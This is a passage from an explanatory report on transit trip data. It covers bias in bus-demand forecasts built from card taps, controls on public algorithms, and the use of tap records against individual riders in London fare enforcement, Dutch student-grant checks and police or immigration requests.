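| 4 | 14 | 6 | 1,000 | 600 | 900 | 360 |

By the fourth year Elm has lost four of its ten buses, although at the start as many people wanted to travel in Elm as in Mill. The forecast of taps was accurate throughout. A test on later weeks wouldn't reveal the error, because the same riders are missing from the data for those weeks too.

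Real authorities make smaller changes and look at more than one number, so a loss this fast is unlikely. But the error is in the same direction wherever planners rely on tap data, and each cut makes the next one look justified.

Multiplying every forecast by the same factor can leave the split of buses between districts uncorrected. If the authority knows that 2,000 people board and only 1,500 tap, it might multiply every forecast by 1.33. Mill then has 1,200 expected passengers and Elm 800, and the buses still divide 12 to 8. The factor has to differ by district, at 1.11 for Mill and 1.67 for Elm. The authority can calculate these factors using automatic passenger counters that record nothing about individuals.

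The result also depends on when the authority compares taps with counters. If it first does so in year 3, it finds 1,000 boardings in Mill and 700 in Elm, and gives back only one of the three buses. The counters miss people who have given up on the bus, because they no longer board. To find them, planners need another source, such as drivers' reports of full buses or a survey in the district.

Counters also don't show where cash riders are going, so an authority that wants to plan a direct route for Elm will have to ask people there where they travel.

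### The Seattle correction

The University of Washington group that held Seattle's bike-share records for the city also worked on a different kind of bias. In *MobilityMirror*, Bill Howe, Babak Salimi and three colleagues wanted to publish trip tables without patterns that might mislead readers or reveal a company's business. For example, if one bike company advertises mainly to men, its trip data could suggest that women in a district don't want to cycle.

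Their method removes a chosen link between two columns and keeps the rest of the table as close to the original as it can. The publisher picks the two columns, such as company and gender, and the circumstances to hold constant, such as start, destination and time of day. For each combination of circumstances, the new count is

new count = (trips with this company × trips by this gender) ÷ all trips.

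Suppose 100 morning trips go from Mill to the station:

| | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60 | 20 | 56 | 24 |
| Company B | 10 | 10 | 14 | 6 |

Company A still has 80 trips and company B 20, and men still made 70 trips and women 30. Both companies now have the same share of women, so the table no longer shows that B attracted relatively more of them.

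Rodriguez and colleagues tested the method on bike trips by 197,049 Seattle riders from June 2017 to May 2018, and on New York taxi trips from January 2013. They compared the change with the random differences between samples drawn from the same data. For the taxi trips, the change was no larger than those differences. For the bike trips, it was nearly twice as large on one of two measures, because only one of the three companies' files recorded gender properly and the other two contained default values. The bike result is therefore weak evidence of how the method handles real differences between companies. When the researchers counted trips by start and destination alone, the change was smaller than the random differences in both datasets.

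They also combined the correction with random noise for privacy. With strict settings on the taxi data, the program withheld any count below 245 and returned nothing. They proved that a program can't meet the strictest version of differential privacy if it publishes only combinations that occur in the data, as the program behind Sydney's Opal release did.

The correction can't help Elm, because it rearranges recorded trips and adds none for people who left no record. It can also hide unfairness by removing the pattern a city needs to see whether a company neglects women or a poor neighbourhood. The city should keep the original table for its own checks and release the corrected one. Rodriguez and colleagues tested how much the data changed, but not whether anyone planned a better service with the result.

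### Public control

Residents of Elm can't challenge a forecast that they have never heard of. Authorities have several ways to open such models to scrutiny, and they differ in how much anyone knows about their effect:

| Control | Where it exists | What is known about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of algorithms | Amsterdam and Helsinki since 2020, the Netherlands as a whole since 2022 | Coverage depends on what officials choose to list, unless the law requires entries |
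| Surveillance ordinance | Several US cities, and BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, since 2018 | Researchers found that officials in Seattle overlooked some algorithms |
| Contract clauses on algorithms | Templates from Amsterdam and from an EU group of public buyers | Templates are available, but their effect on planning models is untested |
| Resident panel | The London borough of Camden, for its data charter, in 2021 | For a bus forecast, only a proposal |

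A register entry typically gives the purpose of a system, the data it uses, the responsible department and a contact. The entry for the route 12 forecast would tell Elm's residents that the authority uses taps to allocate buses. It would be more useful to them if it also gave the share of riders in each district who leave taps, which the authority can calculate from its counters. Britain's experience suggests that requiring entries isn't enough to ensure they are made. Its central government made entries in a national record of algorithms compulsory in 2024, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 by January 2025.

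Surveillance ordinances require a department to describe a technology in public and get the elected council's approval before using it. Seattle's transport department had to do this for sensors that estimated traffic speeds from the Wi-Fi signals of passing phones. A study of the city's 2017 ordinance found that staff had not always recognised that a listed technology relied on algorithms. Such laws may not cover demand forecasts at all, since they usually concern tools that observe identifiable people.

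A contract is the authority's best chance to control a supplier's model, and it has most bargaining power before it signs. For the route 12 forecast the contract should:

- forbid the supplier to train products for other customers on the taps;
- let the authority, or an auditor it names, attack the model and publish the result;
- require error figures by district, measured against passenger counters;
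- require the supplier to retrain after objections, and to delete every version of the model when the contract ends.

The second clause addresses the problem that ended Portland's contract with Replica.

A resident panel could settle questions that have no technical answer, such as whether a district with poor data should keep its buses until somebody has counted the passengers. But such panels are small, and the authority usually picks the topic and can ignore the advice. Ordinary consultation on the timetable has a better record in transport. In Queens, the MTA withdrew its first draft bus network after thousands of comments from residents, who could object because they had a map of the new routes. An authority that publishes a proposed cut with the forecast behind it gives people the same chance to object.

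### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These duties, which include risk management, checks on training data quality and human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The European Parliament approved the change in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the duties will now apply to the Act's list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

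Few planning tools are on the list:

| Transport system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Forecast of boardings by stop | No |
| Software that drafts a timetable from the forecast | No |
| Traffic control in which the AI is a safety component | Yes, for road traffic |
| Software that assigns drivers' work by their behaviour, or rates their performance | Yes |
| Software that decides who gets a free or reduced-price pass | Possibly, if the pass counts as an essential public benefit |
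| Face recognition that picks people out of a station crowd | Yes, where the law allows it at all |
| Safety systems built into trains or buses | Possibly, but existing vehicle and rail laws set the detailed rules |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Somebody worried about Elm would say it demands too little, since its list of high-risk systems never included a model that leads planners to cut four buses an hour from a poor district. Mills notes that disclosure rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but they would cover a chatbot that answers passengers' questions, not a forecast that staff use in the office.

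The authority still has to comply with data protection and equality law, and it can adopt the high-risk duties voluntarily, which the Act encourages. The most useful here is the duty to examine training data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. For the route 12 forecast, the authority can do this by comparing taps with passenger counts in each district before it fits the model.

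## Using trip records in decisions about individual riders

Trip records can lead to a person being fined, losing a grant or being detained. Operators keep records that link the taps made with each card so they can settle fares, handle refunds and count passengers, and for most cards the operator or a bank can find the holder's name. An operator's fraud team can search these records for suspects, and a government agency can ask for one person's journeys. In New York, a weakness in the fare website let anyone with a rider's card details look up that rider's trips.

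### How London looks for fare evaders

TfL estimates that fare evasion costs it more than £130 million a year, and it links about half of all reported violence against its staff to evasion and fare disputes. To find repeat offenders, it built the Irregular Travel Analysis Platform (ITAP), which combines tickets, journeys, passenger details and CCTV. TfL describes what the software looks for in its privacy notice, TfL's *Revenue protection, penalty fares and prosecutions*, and in a strategy from April 2025, TfL's *Revenue protection*. Each pattern can also have an innocent cause:

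| Pattern | What TfL may suspect | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Journeys with only one tap | The rider left through an open gate | The rider tapped in with a card and out with a phone |
| Taps that suggest zone avoidance | The rider hid an expensive central section | The rider took a slower route around the centre |
| Travel without enough money | The rider keeps using an empty account | Wages arrived late |
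| A new digital number for the same bank card | The rider wants to get past a block | The rider bought a new phone |
| A concession pass that seems to have the wrong user | The rider borrowed a relative's pass | The holder started a new job |

TfL accepts that some evasion is accidental, such as mistaken taps by visitors, and plans to answer it with publicity instead of prosecution. For riders who keep appearing in the data, the process runs as follows:

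1. The system can put the card on a deny list, which blocks it from further travel.
2. If the holder has registered the card, the system e-mails advice on tapping in and out. Someone whose stolen card is in use can ask to leave the mailing list.
3. If the pattern continues, the system records the card on an investigation list, with its incomplete journeys and the stations and times its holder regularly uses.
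4. Investigators choose whom to pursue, starting with those who have avoided the most money in total.
5. They match CCTV images to the times when the card touched the barriers, so that staff can recognise the suspect and stop them.
6. TfL may interview the suspect formally and prosecute.

TfL states that a person reviews all available evidence before it takes any action to investigate an individual. It does not say this about the deny list or the e-mails. It may also suspend Oyster cards over irregular purchases or top-ups. Matching CCTV footage matters most for riders who never registered a card, because it gives investigators a face to look for when they don't know the rider's name.

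### What the prosecution figures cover

In 2024 TfL's investigators concentrated on the Underground. TfL (2025) reports that it prosecuted 360 prolific fare evaders there in a year and that courts awarded it more than £400,000, an average of over £1,100 each. In one case, which involved 202 journeys on a single bank card, the court ordered the defendant to pay £1,472.

TfL (2026) counts 14,406 convictions for fare evasion between April 2025 and March 2026, 955 more than the year before, along with 21,533 reports for possible prosecution and 69,001 penalty fares. In one case, a rider who had repeatedly used a bank card on the deny list pleaded guilty, accepted another 181 offences and had to pay £2,131.

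Not all those convictions came from the software, because the totals include people whom inspectors caught on a bus or saw pushing through a gate. TfL does not say how many cases began with a pattern in the taps. The 360 Underground prosecutions equal less than 3 per cent of the roughly 13,450 convictions in the year to March 2025. Court awards in 2025/26 averaged about £180 per conviction, so most cases were probably much smaller than the ones ITAP singles out. The overall evasion rate fell from 3.9 per cent in 2022/23 to 3.5 per cent, but TfL also hired staff and raised penalties in those years, so the figures don't show how much the software contributed.

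None of these documents gives the number of cards on the deny list or the investigation list, the share of flags that were wrong, or the number of riders whom reviewers cleared. Elly Baker, who chairs the London Assembly's transport committee, asked TfL to publish its evasion data. Her letter, *Fare evasion* (Baker, 2025), quotes the head of the passenger watchdog London TravelWatch, who found the data-led strategy "surprisingly data light". He and the committee wanted data on trends and budgets but did not ask for the rate of wrong flags.

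### How many honest riders a search flags

The rate of wrong flags matters because persistent evaders are rare. Suppose an authority searches a million cards with software that finds 90 per cent of the people it is looking for and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

| Search | Targets among the million | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who evades fares | 35,000 | 31,500 | 9,650 | 77% |
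| Persistent evaders | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Persistent evaders, with 0.01% of others flagged | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The figure of 35,000 is based on London's 3.5 per cent fare evasion rate, which TfL measures with ticket surveys and which includes people who push through gates without tapping. The 1,000 is a guess. The software is just as accurate in the middle row as in the top one, but eleven in every twelve riders it flags there are not persistent evaders. For nine in ten flags to be correct, it has to wrongly flag only one rider in 10,000.

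An authority might try to reduce wrong flags by flagging only cards that look suspicious in two separate months. If the wrong flags came from chance alone, this would cut them from 9,990 to about 100. But a rider whose local station has a faulty reader will look suspicious every month. If a tenth of the wrong flags had lasting causes like this, about 1,090 riders would still be wrongly flagged, more than the 900 evaders.

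TfL prioritises the cards with the largest suspected debts, which should exclude many accidental cases, such as a visitor who forgets to tap out twice. This gives less protection to honest regular riders whose usual trips the software wrongly flags as evasion, because each trip adds to the supposed debt. TfL could measure the problem by investigating a random sample of a few hundred flagged cards and publishing how many belonged to honest riders.

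### When software may decide

The GDPR bars organisations from making decisions solely by automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Britain loosened its version in 2025 and now allows most such decisions, provided that people are told about them and keep those same rights.

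A prosecution clearly has legal effects, while a warning e-mail does not. A blocked card is harder to classify, because most riders can pay another way but someone with one bank card and no cash may be unable to get home. An authority can avoid arguing about the classification by letting blocked riders reach a member of staff who can lift the block.

The rule on automated decisions can still apply when a person is involved. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whom to refuse. A fraud score that investigators nearly always follow would raise the same question. The ruling does not bind British courts, but it gives any authority a reason to record how often its reviewers disagree with the software.

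Reviewers also depend on what they can see. A CCTV image can show that a young man is using an older person's pass, but not why somebody didn't tap out. *Tech Industry Transit Systems Endanger Immigrants, Advocates Fear* (Wimbish, 2026) describes a passenger on New York's M4 bus who had paid with her phone. The officer's scanner kept finding a different card on it that had run out of money. She cleared herself by opening her payment history in front of a full bus, which she could do only because the officers told her what the scanner had found.

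### Dutch students and their parents' bus stop

In the Netherlands, the education agency DUO, which pays student grants, used trip records to check claims. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and some claimed it while still living at home. DUO visited addresses and, from August 2015, also asked the card-data company Translink for students' journeys.

The government described the arrangement in answers to parliament, published as Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jetten en Verhoeven* (2017). DUO asked for travel data only when a general inquiry and a home visit had left serious doubts. Translink then supplied the student's name, date of birth and card number, with the date, time and place of every check-in and check-out for the period requested. DUO made 377 such requests and found misuse in 307 (81 per cent). In the other 70 cases it did not establish misuse,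 even after a home visit. The 81 per cent rate is far higher than a search of everybody's taps could achieve, because DUO had already narrowed the group. The count reflects DUO's own conclusions, not the outcome of appeals.

It is uncertain how often requests were made. The government's total averages about four a week up to May 2017, but Translink had told the newspaper De Volkskrant that it received five to ten a week, according to Erasmus Magazine's *By requesting information on students’ movements, DUO breached students’ privacy*.

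A larger problem later emerged in how DUO chose whom to visit. In March 2024 the Dutch government apologised because the risk profile DUO used had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. This discrimination could not be detected from a high success rate among the students DUO investigated, because nobody investigated a comparable group of other students.

### The Hague ruling

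In the case that stopped the practice, DUO visited a student at home and then examined the student's travel data. It concluded that the student did not live at the registered address, reclaimed the difference between the two grants and imposed a fine. The repayment and fine totalled €2,983.31.

On 8 May 2017 the district court in The Hague ruled that DUO had used the travel data unlawfully. Zwenne and Dunnik (2017), in *De belangrijkste privacy- & gegevensbeschermingsuitspraken van dit jaar*, set out its reasoning:

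1. The European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law".
2. That law must be public, and precise enough for citizens to understand which of their data the state collects and why, and on what conditions it may keep and use them.
3. DUO relied on general powers that let inspectors demand information and see business records. Those powers do not cover personal data such as a student's journeys.
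4. The student finance act did not fill the gap, so DUO had no adequate legal ground.

The Dutch Supreme Court had applied the same test three months earlier to the tax authority, which had collected about three billion photographs of number plates to check on some 250,000 taxpayers. The court found that a general duty to collect taxes was not specific enough either. TfL's notice cites a statutory duty to promote efficient transport for both planning and fare enforcement, which raises a comparable question. But British law adds detailed rules on handling data for criminal cases, and a railway checking its own fares is closer to the purpose for which the data was collected than a grant agency checking addresses.

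Immediately after the ruling, Translink stopped supplying data to DUO and ended their agreement. It also refused other inspectors who relied on the same general powers, including several municipalities and the Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions. In November 2017, *Motie van het lid Özdil* (Özdil, 2017), a motion by a member of parliament, proposed that DUO never again request such data without a public prosecutor. The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that she would wait for the appeal.

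### Admissible, but seldom enough

Not all Dutch judges agreed with the court in The Hague. In October 2016, a court in Zeeland-West-Brabant had accepted travel data as evidence. On 5 February 2018, the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest court for such grant disputes, ruled that DUO may in principle rely on travel data to change a grant or impose a fine. But it also ruled that, except in special circumstances, travel data alone do not prove that a student lives somewhere else.

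The same court applied that rule three months later to a student who had registered at a new address in December 2014 (Centrale Raad van Beroep, 2018). In March 2015 two inspectors questioned neighbours. In April the authorities reclassified him as living with his parents and demanded €614.34, and in July they fined him. He appealed, and in June 2016 a court in Rotterdam found the neighbours' accounts too weak.

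The education minister appealed in turn, but had to admit that the two inspectors had lacked the authority to investigate. Because their report could no longer be used, the minister asked Translink for records of the student's journeys from 8 December 2014 to 25 June 2016. Almost every day, his first and last stops were within walking distance of his parents' home.

This is the usual method of inferring a home from taps, and it was right for nearly all the frequent riders tested in London. The judge still held that it was not enough, partly because the student had offered an explanation for his travel, which the judgment does not repeat. Bits of Freedom's *Sharing of travel data violated students’ privacy* gives the example of a student with a room elsewhere who sleeps at home for months to be near a seriously ill parent. An investigator could correctly infer from the taps where the student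 slept but wrongly conclude that the student had moved back.

The student won on 9 May 2018, more than three years after the original decision. The minister had promised at the hearing to withdraw the fine if the appeal failed.

The rule on corroboration allows for the authorities' strongest argument, that fraud exists and travel data can expose it, but prevents them from using trip records in place of a failed investigation. Its weakness is that it applies only in court, so it did not help students who paid without appealing.

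### Searching Beijing for pickpockets

DUO looked at the taps of people it already suspected. In a 2016 study, Bowen Du, Hui Xiong and colleagues instead searched the transit records of about six million Beijing passengers for pickpockets. They reasoned that most people travel to get somewhere, while pickpockets wander, making unnecessary changes and stops that fit no routine.

The researchers first used software to set aside passengers with ordinary travel patterns, because a city has too few known thieves to train a program on all passengers. They then trained a second program on the cards of known pickpockets and used it to sort the unusual passengers who remained.

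The system found about 93 per cent of the known pickpockets, but only about one in fourteen of the people it flagged was a known pickpocket. For every hundred known pickpockets, it would therefore find 93 and flag about 1,200 other people. Some of those people may have been thieves whom nobody had caught, in which case the system is more accurate than these figures suggest. But it may be worse at finding uncaught thieves than known ones, because those who avoid arrest may travel less conspicuously.

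Flags on long, irregular journeys could help police choose which stations to patrol, and officers would then act on what they saw there. Stopping or questioning people because they were flagged would be much harder to defend. Couriers, tourists and homeless people who ride to keep warm also make such journeys, and they would have no way of knowing why officers kept approaching them.

### How police and immigration officers ask

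Police usually begin with a person or a place and ask for the matching records. The legal force of the request varies:

- In the Netherlands, Translink answers binding demands from police and prosecutors under the Code of Criminal Procedure. It also helps them find missing people, such as children or people with dementia, on the ground that a life may depend on it.
- In Britain, data protection law permits TfL to give the police data for preventing or detecting crime, but does not by itself compel it to do so.
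- In the United States, police may use a subpoena, a court order or a warrant. Immigration officers can sign administrative subpoenas themselves, but need a court to enforce them if the recipient refuses.

Translink did not count the demands it received or tell riders about them. Telling riders can be impossible during an investigation, but a yearly total would not harm any investigation. Without a total, nobody can tell whether demands are rare or routine.

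American law on fare taps is unsettled. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie* decision protects even two hours of phone location data but left in place the older rule that people have no privacy in bank records, and a tap made with a bank card resembles both kinds of record. A New York bill would forbid the MTA to give fare data to police and government agencies without a warrant. State senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in February 2025, and it was still in committee in July 2026, Wimbish reports.

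### Cubic and Palantir

The bill has become more urgent because of who runs the fare systems. The Intercept (2022) reported that Cubic, which also sells equipment to the US military, had won contracts for contactless fare systems in eight of the ten largest American transit networks. On 4 December 2025 Cubic announced a partnership with Palantir, whose software helps the US immigration agency ICE find people to deport.

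Immigrants' advocates in New York and Los Angeles fear that Palantir will pass riders' trip records to ICE. This is technically plausible, since a bank card identifies its holder and the taps show where that person boards. Cubic has advertised that its de-identified transit data can serve "research, monetization schemes, and other internal and external purposes". When Wimbish asked how they handle riders' information, Cubic did not respond and the MTA declined to answer detailed questions.

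Nobody has shown that such a transfer took place. In its announcement, Cubic describes using Palantir's software to speed up its supply chain, purchasing, manufacturing, "transportation" and commercial operations, and to win new revenue from transport and defence customers. Cubic doesn't mention riders or their trips, and it doesn't explain "transportation", which could mean anything from shipping parts to running fare systems.

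Advocates can point to a transfer of Medicaid data. In January 2026, federal health officials improperly gave ICE information about millions of people in the health programme, and ICE passed it to Palantir, according to court filings described in NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Palantir says it has since purged the data. The case shows that information people give to get a public service can reach ICE without permission. However, the Medicaid data moved between federal agencies, whereas the MTA answers to New York State.

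The MTA could resolve much of the dispute by publishing whether Palantir's software has access to the fare database, which contract clause prevents Cubic from reusing the data, and how many government demands each company has received. Commercial secrecy may get in the way. In 2024 Cubic sued the Los Angeles transit agency to stop it from releasing pricing data.

The amount of data on riders is growing. S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York privacy group, objects to an MTA trial of fare gates at ten stations. Cubic and another supplier use cameras and sensors in the gates to record people suspected of not paying. The MTA has a case for the trial because it estimates that it lost nearly a billion dollars to unpaid fares in a year. Riders who fear immigration officers can buy a fare card with cash, but Los Angeles campaigner Eric Sheehan objects that few places outside the main transit hubs accept cash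 for the cards.

### New York's open trip history

In August 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox showed that a rider's movements could leak without any request for records. Engadget's *NYC’s transit agency disables feature* describes how the website of OMNY, the MTA's contactless payment system, let anyone who entered a bank card's number and expiry date see the card's past seven days of trips without a password. A former partner who had once photographed the card could learn which station its owner entered every morning.

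The MTA wanted riders without an account to be able to check their own trips, which privacy law also encourages. According to 404 Media's *NYC Subway Will Disable ‘Feature’ That Leaked Trip History*, the MTA disabled the trip-history page about a day after the report.

Cox then found a similar weakness in the accounts. With a target's card details, he could see trips going back to March, as he explains in 404 Media's *MTA Privacy Issue Potentially Exposed Months Worth of Trip Histories to Stalkers*. The MTA also removed trip histories from accounts, so riders lost a way to check their fares. It could have secured the service by making a small temporary charge to the card and asking for the exact amount, which only someone who can see the bank account would know. That would not stop a partner who shares that bank account.

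*Transit payment systems and traveler tracking* (Papers, Please!, 2023) argues that removing the MTA's lookup page does not solve the main problem, which lies in the payment system itself. The criticism is fair, because the MTA closed the page to strangers but kept the records.

### What short retention prevents

An investigator, a hacker and a jealous partner can only reach records that still exist, so the retention period limits all of them at once. Take a request made on 1 July 2026 about a commuter who makes 60 taps a month:

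| Record | Kept for | Reaches back to | Taps available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys linked to an Oyster card, under TfL's long-standing rule | 8 weeks | 6 May 2026 | About 110 |
| Taps in Translink's database | Up to 18 months | 1 January 2025 | About 1,080 |
| TfL's electronic files on penalty fares and prosecutions | Up to 7 years | 1 July 2019 | Those in the file |

The Dutch student's case depended on Translink keeping links for 18 months. The minister asked for evidence about a grant for January to September 2015 only after losing in court in June 2016. If Translink had deleted links after eight weeks, it would have had none left from that period. In New York, the lookup page exposed about 14 of such a commuter's taps, while the accounts exposed hundreds.

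When an operator keeps trip records only briefly, a rider who notices a wrong charge after three months can no longer prove where she went, and a student can no longer use his taps to show that he did live at his registered address. Persistent evasion is also harder to establish from a short record. To investigate evasion, the operator can keep longer histories only for cards that a member of staff has reviewed and put under investigation. Riders can keep their own evidence if the operator lets them download their trips before it deletes the links between trips and cards. Planners lose little, since they can keep the totals.

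Deleting trip records works only if copies are deleted too. TfL explains in its notice how long it keeps penalty and prosecution files, but gives no period for entries on the investigation list that never lead to a case. Such an entry can contain a rider's usual stations and times, which would be useful to a stalker.

### Limits on requests and decisions

The most effective limit so far has been the requirement for a specific law. Bits of Freedom points out that Translink had promised in its own terms to hand over data only for criminal investigations, but inspectors obtained its records anyway until a judgment from The Hague stopped all those who relied on general powers. A law that allows other uses should name the agency, the purpose, the data fields and the longest period the agency may request, so that an inspector checking an address in spring 2015 cannot collect journeys from summer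 2016.

If a warrant is required, a judge with no interest in the result checks each request. Approval by a prosecutor, as Özdil proposed, gives less protection because prosecutors work on the same side as the police. Emergencies such as a missing child need a faster process, and a judge can review those requests afterwards.

Evidence from another source should corroborate the tap records. For a student, that could be a lawful home visit. For a suspected fare evader, a CCTV image shows who used the card, but the investigator still needs evidence that the person meant to avoid paying, such as continued use after a warning they can be shown to have received.

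Riders can use the other limits only if they are told about a search of their records, because they cannot contest a search they don't know about. An agency can delay this notice until it has finished investigating, but should then tell everyone whose records it obtained, including those it cleared. DUO established no misuse in the cases of 70 students, who had as much interest in knowing about the search as the other 307.

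Human review needs testing like any other part of the system. An authority can add invented cases with innocent explanations to the reviewers' queue and publish how many they clear. If the reviewers clear hardly any, they are approving the software's output without examining it.

Appeals corrected the Dutch error, but slowly, and few people would go to that much trouble over €614.34. An authority can speed up appeals by sending the rider the tap records, the images and the reason for the flag with the first letter, and by not collecting the money until someone independent has decided. If a card is blocked, the authority has to answer the same day, because the rider may be standing at a ticket barrier.
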